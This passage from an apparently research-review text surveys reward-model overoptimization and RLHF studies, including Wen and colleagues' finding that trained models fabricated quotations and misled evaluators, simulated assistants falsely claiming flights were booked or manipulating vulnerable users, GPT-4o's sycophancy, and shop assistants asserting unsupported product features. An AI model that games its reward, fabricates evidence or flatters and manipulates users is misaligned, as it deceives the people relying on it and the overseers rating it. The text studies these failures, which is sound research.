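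The template probably comes from the training data. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and people who write such posts usually have a grievance and want advice. A reward model could easily learn to score any summary higher for including grievances and pleas. One test of the final reward models supports this guess. It added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters aren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, and the larger one did so 75% of the time.

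The labelers disliked the overoptimized summaries, so the experiment shows a policy exploiting errors in the reward model, not people being fooled. Readers can tell that the gymnastics summary is bad, so fresh ratings can correct the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did a mild version of this when they trained their final reward model on data that included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the previous reward model. Testing whether training can mislead the raters themselves requires experiments that compare people's judgments with the truth.

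### What the reward model had learned

The reward model could detect at least one kind of factual error. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person performed the action, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. A measure based on shared words would score the two versions almost the same.

The reward model overvalued length. Labelers had made small edits to improve some summaries, and other people then compared the two versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, both rates were about 89%. A policy could therefore raise its score by padding its summaries.

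Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048. The formula given earlier for its drift can be derived as follows. A summary that scores higher than a share u of the supervised model's summaries is n × u^(n−1) times as likely to come out of best-of-n as out of a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning summaries, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

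Best-of-n sampling produces a KL divergence from the supervised model of only 6.6, even with 2,048 samples. At the same predicted rating, labelers found summaries from best-of-n and from reinforcement learning about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the supervised model. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect quite different amounts of optimization, depending on the method.

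The researchers used the same setup to compare their reward models with ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Selecting summaries by ROUGE also led to overoptimization. Quality peaked after less selection and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

ROUGE was also poor at identifying the better of two good summaries. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained on ratings. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from about 70% to 62%. But labelers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on summaries from the models trained on ratings, because differences between consistently decent summaries are hard to judge.

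### A formula for the rise and fall

Testing overoptimization with people is expensive because each point on the curve needs many new judgments. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The tasks were general written instructions rather than summaries.

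Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The gold score, measured from the starting point, closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method and the reward model. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.

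Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach, and the gain there is 1.25. A better reward model with β = 0.1 would double the gain at the peak, but the peak would be at a KL divergence of 25. Reaching it would take around 200 billion samples, so in practice best-of-n would never overoptimize that reward model.

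With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. So the decline is gentler, at least by this measure of distance. The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The best-of-n formula passed a proper test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also varied the ingredients:

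- **Larger reward models** had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. The improvement was smooth enough to predict.
- **More comparisons** helped as well, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.
- **A larger policy** started out better and gained less from training. It reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one.
- **A KL penalty** had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty were no better than policies trained without it, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

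The finding about the penalty is somewhat disappointing, since developers often rely on it as their main protection. In this experiment, the penalty kept the policy from changing too much but didn't make the changes any better.

Independent normal noise, as in the earlier table, can't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues think most of the decline comes from outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, because its scores are less reliable on such outputs. The KL 250 summaries fit this explanation well.

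The setup also excludes rater error by design. It treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so the only possible mistake is to mispredict them. If the gold model scored reassuring answers too highly, a policy that exploited this would appear in these curves as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Overoptimization since 2025

Newer studies confirm that the problem persists and show more about what reduces it. Most still use the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a large model replaces human raters.

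One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs and then continue training the policy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a fixed amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Because log k grows more slowly as k increases, each extra round should help less than the one before.

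In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds on general instructions, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller policies and reward models. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model each time kept a positive score at the same divergence. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

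Wolf and colleagues also found that when a new round of training started from an overoptimized policy instead of the supervised model, the policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Their policies had 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to commercial systems.

How much do additional comparisons help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a theoretical answer. In their model the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, then no method of training can raise average quality by more than

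σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Two limits on selection explain the bound. A KL divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of e^K responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so the developer can't do better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization can't improve the result and only risks exploiting errors.

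Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two. It does rule out anything close to steady growth with the amount of data. The square root of log M increases by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

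In some runs they also added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. The general pattern survived, because random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons. This is reassuring about careless raters, but a bias that raters share wouldn't cancel out in the same way.

Reward models still tend to have the kinds of biases that Stiennon and colleagues found. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that they often rely on length, formatting and style, and that quality under best-of-n sampling commonly rises and then falls as n increases. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across different training methods and model sizes, including methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

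The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. Depending on how the errors relate to quality, selection can also improve outputs steadily, make them worse from the start, or make them worse and then better. The earlier calculations included both a steady loss and a rise and fall.

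Developers also can't rely on benchmarks to find a reward model that remains reliable during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' scores on its own accuracy test with the performance of policies trained with them. Nine strong reward models ranged in accuracy from 49.8 to 68.5. After reinforcement learning, the policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best one came from the reward model with the second-lowest accuracy.

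Many developers now use generative reward models, language models that write out a verdict instead of producing only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies overoptimization in these models on a story-writing task. Its gold model has 32 billion parameters and learned from readers' votes on stories people had posted to Reddit. No person judged the stories the trained policies wrote.

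The paper raises the possibility that, as a policy's outputs move away from the training data, reward models fall back on the preferences of the language models they started from. If the gold model and the smaller reward models have similar starting points, they could then agree for reasons unrelated to what readers like, and some overoptimization would look like progress. The paper suggests comparing the gold model's judgments with those of the same model before it was trained on any votes, on both human-written stories and outputs from late in the policy's training. This comparison would show only where the gold model's preferences came from, and people would still have to read the stories to find out whether they had improved.

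## Does training on human feedback make people worse at spotting errors?

Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' verdicts with the truth before and after RLHF, and found that evaluators accepted far more wrong outputs after it. Other researchers later found that the training had left out most of the source material, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed. Separate evidence suggests that confident wording hides errors from raters, and that ratings from users are riskier to train on than ratings from paid annotators.

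### People against an answer key

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people with no time limit settled the correct answers. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and a model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's unit tests, small automatic checks that averaged 34 per problem.

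The researchers started with two models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, and first trained them to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning then used one of three training signals:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's evaluations of arguments about QuALITY passages.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors submit their own prompts and choose the better of two models' replies.
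- For programs, a simple rule rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest unit tests.

The rule stood in for a human rater. In a pilot study, evaluators had often judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. Their verdicts correlated almost as strongly with the rule (0.59) as with each other (0.63), but less strongly with whether the program was correct (0.49).

For the main experiment, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge programs. They had dismissed other candidates after a training round for cheating or for agreeing blindly with the model. Evaluators had 3 minutes for an answer, with the whole passage on the screen, or 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts. They did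 not know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one, and none of them judged the same question twice.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. The table gives the results for 250 questions per dataset.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
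|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. For models trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

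The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept. Wen and colleagues measured it only on questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, so that the comparison didn't depend on which questions each model missed. Their sampling left roughly 100 such questions in each setup, few enough that chance could easily move each increase in the rate by about 13 points in either direction. All three increases were larger than that.

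If accuracy didn't change, the other two columns show how many of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. Each additional wrong output that evaluators accept adds one approval and one mistake, while each additional correct output they accept adds one approval and removes one mistake. The increase in accepted wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and error. For the general reward model, that is (9.4 + 7.4) / 2 = 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. For programs, it is nearly the whole rise. For the task-specific reward model, it is 10.8 points, more than the rise in approval, because evaluators also accepted 4.8 points fewer correct answers.

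Wen and colleagues describe this as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate. The outputs had become harder to judge, though the evaluators were no less capable than before. The evaluators were also still trying. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more variety.

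Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% with programs, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The increase was statistically significant in all three setups, but barely so for programs (p = 0.049), which only 10 people evaluated.

### How wrong outputs got through

The starting model also invented evidence, but not very well. On one question, about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, both models wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting model gave a loose argument that publishers could attract more authors and invest in their operations. The trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers, dates and a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. An evaluator cited these fabricated statistics as a reason to agree.

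In other cases the trained model used real fragments of the passage to support a wrong answer. This cherry-picking is the closest thing in the experiment to persuasive selection. A reader who checks a fragment against the passage will find it there, and has to read further to learn that it doesn't support the conclusion. Wen and colleagues give examples of both tactics but don't report how often the model used each one, so we can't tell how much of the rise in false positives came from choosing facts and how much from inventing them.

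Training also removed some of the signs evaluators had relied on. The starting model sometimes defended one option and then chose the other, which made its errors easy to catch. The trained model was more consistent, whether its answer was right or wrong. Its reasoning could still contain a false causal claim, but a subtler one.

Errors in programs also became harder to spot after training. Evaluators often began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual input, and the trained model wrote fewer of these. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied on testing instead. But the programs tended to pass the evaluators' simple tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official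 tests, and the evaluator quickly found the error because the code was clearly organized.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad outputs automatically, using a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. A similar method had detected deliberately planted bad behavior in another model almost perfectly. On the model trained with RLHF, their classifier did little better than guessing.

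As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a reward for being correct, and evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. For questions, however, this reward didn't depend on the argument, and the arguments were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often answered that they were unsure, which didn't count as approval. The control shows that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the choice of reward, but it doesn't show which flaw in the original rewards caused the larger rise in false positives.

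### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that the main flaw was missing information. The researchers wanted to build on the experiment and started by running its code. Their trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that came with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

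Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the models' inputs. The code cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of their average length. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories, it judged that the shortened ones lacked the text needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so the policy usually had to guess.

The reward models received even less information, scoring the question, the two options and the argument without any of the story, so they had no way to tell an accurate quotation from an invented one. In terms of the earlier calculation, their predicted ratings could depend heavily on persuasiveness (P) and hardly at all on faithfulness (F). A policy that couldn't find the right answer could still learn to make its guess more convincing.

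An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the paper doesn't discuss the omission or mention that the policy's stories were cut short.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and three changes. They used the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

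To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompts but restored the truncation. Accuracy stayed near chance, but unlike in their run of the original code, it didn't fall as the predicted rating rose. The large improvement in accuracy therefore depended on having the stories, but the new model or the new prompts were enough to prevent the decline. Each run took eight high-end GPUs about three days, and the researchers didn't have the budget to test the model and prompts separately.

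Several parts of the original result remain untested. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, though that model also worked without the stories. For programming, they made only small checks and found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, hard-to-read programs.

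The original researchers replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They called the experiment a model organism, meaning a system built to have a failure that researchers want to study. In their view, withholding the story imitated raters who don't have time to check a long article. They added that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the line between intended and unintended deception.

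The comparison with hurried raters is only partly fair, because a rater with three minutes and the passage can check at least one quotation, while a reward model without the passage can't check any. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the debate research that inspired this design had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The original paper says it studied "a standard RLHF pipeline", which is hard to reconcile with calling the setup a model organism. A developer who wanted correct answers about a document would normally give the reward model the document.

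### What survives

The human measurements remain valid even though the judge used in training had no access to the source passage. Evaluators accepted more wrong outputs after the policy was trained, and they had the whole passage in front of them. This is more troubling than if they had lacked it too, because what the policy learned from satisfying that judge also worked on people who could check the source, at least when they had only three minutes.

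The new accuracy figures are compatible with this. The false positive rate is measured only on wrong outputs, and a more accurate model can still make its remaining errors more convincing, though nobody has measured whether this happens. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected experiment, while the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. Users would be better off overall, but they would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

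The run with the restored truncation is weak evidence against the original finding. Chandna and colleagues looked for a rise in the predicted rating together with a fall in accuracy, but accuracy changed little in the original human result. A model could therefore have the same effect on people without showing the pattern they looked for.

The question-answering experiment doesn't support the claim that standard RLHF makes people worse at spotting errors. The policy mostly couldn't determine the answer, and the reward model couldn't check it. The 24-point increase is therefore not a sensible estimate for a system without those limitations, where the effect could be much smaller or even zero.

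The programming result is stronger, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the program. Its weakness is that the training used no human ratings. The researchers observed how people test programs, rewarded the policy for writing programs that passed similar tests, and found that people then missed errors in its programs. This is good evidence that optimizing for a shallow check makes errors harder to catch for people who use the same check. It doesn't show whether a reward model trained on human ratings would have had the same effect on the policy.

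As of late 2026, no published study seems to have repeated the human evaluation with the training problems fixed. The nearest recent work, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), instead rewards language models for shifting a listener's beliefs and finds a substantial increase in misaligned behavior, including fabrication. The reward favored whatever moved beliefs most, whether or not it was honest. Adding explicit guidance about strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that took alignment into account made the models both better aligned and more persuasive. But RLHF rewards persuasion only indirectly, if raters happen to like it, so these results can't replace a repeat of the human evaluation.

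### Confident errors

A less direct approach is to look for weaknesses in raters that training could exploit. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for one such weakness without reinforcement learning. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things, with hidden instructions to answer cautiously, authoritatively or in their usual way. Crowdworkers then checked the outputs for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

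| Style of the output | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. For every 100 outputs that the researchers marked as factually wrong, the crowdworkers would have marked 57 in the cautious style, 21 in the usual style and 9 in the authoritative style. These figures leave out replies in which the model refused to answer. The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but presumably many didn't, or didn't check very hard.

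The researchers checked 300 outputs for each type of error, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. But in the authoritative style, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers is too wide to be explained by chance or by differences in length and number of claims. There was a similar gap for outputs that misrepresented the request, which for a summary includes the article. Crowdworkers reported this error in 2.6% of authoritative outputs, and the researchers in 19.3%.

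Training could exploit this weakness only if it affects the ratings. In an earlier part of the study, one group of crowdworkers gave 900 outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked the errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered it, but by much less. In the later part, overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the outputs seemed. Hosking and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may seem more assertive.

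Hosking and colleagues have little evidence about RLHF itself. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when both received the same quality score. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

One of their smaller findings is that crowdworkers who had just checked an output for particular errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. Developers can apparently change what scores depend on by changing what raters do first. OpenAI's summarization team did something similar when it asked labelers to write down their interpretation of a summary before reading the post.

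People's ratings may be less settled than they look. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare texts and then secretly swapped their stated preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of their original choices were lightly held, though not necessarily wrong, and that how researchers put the question could influence them. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of a reward model's training labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the standard measure of the model's accuracy. A developer who watched only that measure could miss a serious problem in the ratings.

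### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that it has already led to misleading behavior in commercial systems. They attribute those cases to user feedback, which they consider importantly different from annotator feedback.

Annotators are people a developer pays to judge outputs. The developer can train them, give them the source, pay for careful work and dismiss those who do badly. They usually have no personal stake in the answer. Users rate replies to their own questions, for free and without instructions, often with a single click. They may want a particular answer, and they typically rate the reply before seeing how it turns out. But users know some things that annotators don't, such as whether a reply solved their problem, so their feedback is also valuable.

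The distinction isn't always clear. Wen and colleagues trained their general reward model on votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who are closer to users than to trained annotators. They describe such feedback as often coming from anonymous, untrained people who may spend about a minute on it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues.) They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, on conversations that language models playing users had rated up or down. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

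One of the simulated settings resembles summarization because the user can learn what happened only from the assistant. The user asks the assistant to do a task such as booking a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip so that the user would give up on it.

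In another setting, where users discussed personal problems, Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

Ratings from 2% of users can affect training even when the other 98% give sensible ratings, because a chatbot can adapt its reply to the conversation. Suppose, as an invented example, that encouragement raises the rating by one point from vulnerable users and lowers it by one point from everybody else. A chatbot that encouraged all its users would lose 0.96 points on average, so training would discourage this behavior. But if it encourages only the users who seem vulnerable, it gains a point in those conversations and loses nothing in the others. As discussed earlier, whether selection does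 harm depends on the sign of the covariance between faithfulness and the rating. That sign can differ from one prompt to the next, and an average over all users will hide the prompts where it is negative.

Annotators are harder to target in this way, because a prompt usually contains no clue about who will rate the answer. A policy trained on their ratings can still exploit weaknesses they share, such as a tendency to trust confident writing.

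The experiment made targeting easier than it might be in practice. The vulnerable users' background information suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the researchers designed those users' ratings to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues say the simulated feedback is plausible for some minorities of users but doesn't represent users in general. Real users might reveal less about themselves or punish bad advice later.

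The targeting also made the problem hard to find. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training improved those scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

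OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes, including ones involving the model's memory and newer data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

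OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had been used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in that feedback. The flattery became obvious within days of the full release, but a missing fact might not have been noticed so quickly.

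## Does training for approval change which true facts are told?

Most of the failures described so far involved false statements, such as invented quotations or a flight booking that never happened. A model can also earn a better rating by changing which true facts it reports. Experiments rarely separate the two, because a model that writes freely can do both in the same answer. Systems that can only quote can't make anything up, so they give the clearest evidence about selection.

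### One sentence from the passage

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built programs that persuade by quoting. They used reading exercises from English exams for Chinese students, with multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers teachers had written to be plausible. Each program, called an evidence agent, received one of the answers, right or wrong, and had to find the sentence in the passage that would best convince a judge of it. The judge was a question-answering model. In symbols, the agent for answer i looked for the sentence s that maximizes

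p(i | s, Q, A),

where Q is the question, A is the list of answers, and p is the probability the judge gives to answer i after reading only s. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge. Others learned to predict how the judge would react.

The researchers then replaced the judge with people, who saw the question, the answers and one sentence, but not the passage. The table shows how often these people chose the agent's answer on the larger of two exam collections.

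| Who picked the sentence | Readers choosing the agent's answer when it was right | Readers choosing the agent's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence shown) | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| A person | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| An agent that tried every sentence on the judge | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| An agent that predicted the judge's reaction | 74.6% | 31.1% |

A single sentence, copied word for word, roughly doubled the share of readers who picked a given wrong answer. The agents had learned nothing from people, yet the best of them chose sentences about as well as people did. Right answers gained more (22 points) than wrong ones (15 points), but selection could still mislead readers.

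One passage was a conversation about how life might change in the next 50 years. The question was what the speakers were discussing, and the right answer was possible changes in the future. The wrong answers were computers in the future and people's imagination. For each of the three answers, an agent found a sentence in the conversation that made the judge more than 99% confident in that answer.

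Agents that tried every sentence on the judge convinced fewer people than agents that predicted its reaction. Perez and colleagues suggest that an exhaustive search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the judge through a quirk of the model but doesn't persuade people. This would be equivalent to exploiting reward-model error. The sentences that also persuaded people exploited the fact that neither the judge nor the readers could see the rest of the passage. But the human test used only 100 questions, so the difference between the two kinds of agent may be due to chance.

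The agents did much less damage when they competed. In another test, the agents for all the answers added sentences to a shared pool, which amounts to a short summary of the passage. Readers of the pool saw an average of 3.3 sentences instead of 18.2. With the best agents, they answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.3% for readers of the full passage and 52.5% for readers with no text. Sentences that people had picked without taking a side were about as useful as the pool (73.5%).

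These results show that choosing which true facts to tell can be enough to mislead people, and that a model can learn to do this from an imperfect judge. They don't show that training for approval would teach a model to do it, because the researchers told each agent which answer to support. Nobody assigns a side to a summarizer, so for it to learn the same behavior, the ratings would have to favor one side.

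### References chosen for the rater

The question-answering system in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to ordinary training for approval. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web, open pages, quote passages from them and write answers that cited the quotations. People compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The best system used best-of-n sampling: it generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, people preferred its answers to those written by human demonstrators using the same browser.

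The references were meant to make the labelers' job easier, since checking whether a quotation supports a claim takes a minute, while checking whether the claim is true can take expertise and hours of research. But the model also chose the quotations. Even a labeler who carefully checks every claim against its reference won't learn about a page that contradicts the answer if the model read the page without quoting it or never opened it.

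Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards the model for cherry-picking references that labelers will find convincing, even when those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They expect this problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggest debate as a possible remedy, with models looking for evidence both for and against a claim, somewhat like the competing agents above.

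The researchers also report "early signs" of cherry-picking, but their evidence is thin. They point out that the model usually accepted whatever a question assumed. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. GPT-3 may well have done this before anyone rated its answers, and the researchers attribute some of the system's biases to GPT-3. They didn't measure whether training on comparisons made the choice of references more one-sided. The trained system was also more truthful than GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. The warning about cherry-picking therefore rests mainly on an argument about incentives, though I think it would be hard to design a labeling procedure of this kind that avoids those incentives.

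### A shop assistant with private information

Liang and colleagues measured how training a model for user satisfaction affects both false claims and paltering. Their main test simulates an online shop where a user is choosing between three products, such as vacuum cleaners, and can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of up to eight features for each product, but some entries may be missing. The user asks for a particular feature and relies on the assistant to find out which products have it.

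In a controlled version, the researchers varied the assistant's table, listing the requested feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. They chose the cheapest product because users would be happiest to hear that it has what they want. They tested 1,200 scenarios under each of the three conditions, for a total of 3,600 cases. Another language model classified each reply by whether the assistant had said that the product had the feature.

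| What the assistant knew about the feature | Llama 3 8B claimed the product had it, before → after RLHF | Llama 2 7B claimed the product had it, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

These changes are very large. After training, both models told users most of the time that the product had the feature, regardless of what the table showed. The training rewarded satisfaction measured before a buyer could find out what the product was like. But the table counts false and unsupported claims, so by itself it is evidence of fabrication, not of a change in which true facts the models told.

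Had the models become confused about the products, or had they stopped reporting what they knew? To find out, the researchers asked each model separately, in a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature. They took the probability the model put on "yes" as its belief p. They then compared p with the claim y that the model made to the user, where y is 1 if it said that the product had the feature and 0 if it said that it didn't. Their Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth, is

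BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim:

r(p, y) = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief when the model claims the feature is present, μ₀ is the average belief when it claims the feature is absent, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that the feature is present.

Suppose an assistant gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of having the feature. If it claims the feature only for the first two, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for the third, r falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. If it claims the feature for one product at 0.9 and one at 0.1, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. If it claims the feature only for the last two, the index is 0 again, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs.

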